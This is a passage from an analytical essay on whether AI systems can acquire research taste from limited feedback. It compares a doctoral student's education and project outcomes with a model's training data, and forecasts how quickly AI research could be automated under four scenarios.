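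Reed makes an exception for coding, because a programmer's work is text that a model can read and produce. Machine learning research is partly like coding. Its papers, like chess commentary, explain the finished work but leave out most of the choices. Its logs are more like records of the games. A company can also have its models do new research, because the work takes place on computers it owns.

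This gives AI systems plenty of practice at tactical decisions. Reed's objection applies more strongly to strategic ones. He argues that some information doesn't exist until people make their choices, and the student's data filter matters to other researchers only if they decide to use it. But a company that wants better models can ignore its projects' popularity and check whether they improved the models, though it then has to decide what counts as an improvement. Reed notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a test of programming skill, and judging a research direction is harder than judging a bug fix.

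### Does a researcher's education count?

Knoche's argument about teenage drivers also applies to doctoral students. The student had at least sixteen years of education before she chose her first project, and the count of thirty outcomes leaves all of it out.

Little of that education gave her feedback on choosing problems. If she did 20 marked exercises a day, 190 days a year, for 16 years, she got about 60,000 marks, several times as many as all the feedback from her first ten years of research. But a teacher chose nearly every exercise and knew the answer. She might have chosen her own question only in two or three school projects and a final-year dissertation. Adding these to her thirty outcomes would hardly change the total.

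Her education affected how much she could learn from each outcome. When a data filter fails, she can think of plausible reasons because she knows some statistics, has written a lot of code, and has some idea of how experimental results can be misleading. Sourbut similarly distinguishes general habits of exploration that carry over between fields, such as being open-minded and looking for novelty, from taste in a particular field, which takes experience in that field. Her schooling is therefore better treated as part of the explanation for her sample efficiency than as additional feedback on her taste.

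A fair comparison counts general education for both the student and the model, or for neither. It would therefore be misleading to compare the student's thirty outcomes with the trillions of tokens in a model's general training. If general education counts, the model has had far more text. If it doesn't, what remains is how much more each needs to see to learn taste, and that gap can be small. Gong and colleagues' best model beat journal editors at sorting management pitches after learning from about as many papers as a senior editor has probably seen. That is one narrow skill, though, and Patel could point to many others for which companies have had to buy enormous amounts of data.

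Including education also keeps part of the argument that little reward can be enough plausible. People may be able to learn taste from a few dozen outcomes because they already know so much, and models know a lot too. In comments on Knoche's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes gave a reason to doubt this argument. He said that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in thirty hours. If one could, he argued, companies would surely have used it instead of collecting so much driving data. Byrnes also observed that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as everyone else at tasks that don't need the missing senses, so a huge amount of sensory experience can't be what makes people learn quickly.

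Knoche agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but he gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is much less driving than companies use now and much more than a teenager needs. If research taste is similar, a model with excellent general knowledge could learn it from far fewer outcomes than Patel's ratios imply, though still more than a person gets in a career.

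### Forecasts in four cases

Forecasts about training AI researchers should depend on how much feedback people get while learning to choose projects, and on whether AI systems can get the same kinds of feedback.

If human feedback is sparse and AI systems can get the same kind by running whole projects and seeing how they turn out, then how soon they develop research taste depends mainly on their sample efficiency. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would need 30 outcomes, which a company could get in six months by running 30 six-month projects at once. A model that needed 30,000 outcomes would take 15 years if the company ran 1,000 projects at a time, or 18 months if it could afford to run 10,000. Forecasters should therefore watch how many outcomes models need and how much money companies can save by having them learn from small projects instead of large ones.

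If human researchers get little feedback and AI systems can get even less, perhaps because full-sized projects use too much hardware, people will keep choosing the projects while AI systems carry them out. The time people spend choosing then limits how much research can speed up. If choosing takes a tenth of a project's time and AI makes the rest instantaneous, research goes at most ten times faster. AI systems could still have excellent tactical taste, so their results on benchmarks with quick scores would make them look closer to replacing researchers than they were.

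If people rely on plentiful feedback and AI systems can get it too, human success would no longer show that a learner can manage with little reward, but AI systems wouldn't have to. Strategic taste should then arrive soon after the other research skills, once companies have collected enough records and run enough experiments to keep them current. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Their scenario begins once AI systems can automate AI research, so taste mainly affects when it starts, and in this case forecasters would have little reason to forecast a later start.

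Progress would be slowest if people depend on plentiful feedback that AI systems can't get, such as private advice and news of unrecorded failures. Studying human researchers would then not show how a model could learn from less feedback. Forethought considers a related handicap, that AI systems that have overtaken people can no longer learn from better human examples. Each further step of progress might take 50% longer, but progress could still accelerate, with steps of 12, 8 and 5 months becoming steps of 18, 12 and 7½ months. This example is less reassuring about the period before AI systems match human researchers, when missing feedback on strategic decisions could hold them back for years. A company can shorten that period by recording its research meetings and keeping the results of abandoned projects, but it would have to start well before it needed the data.
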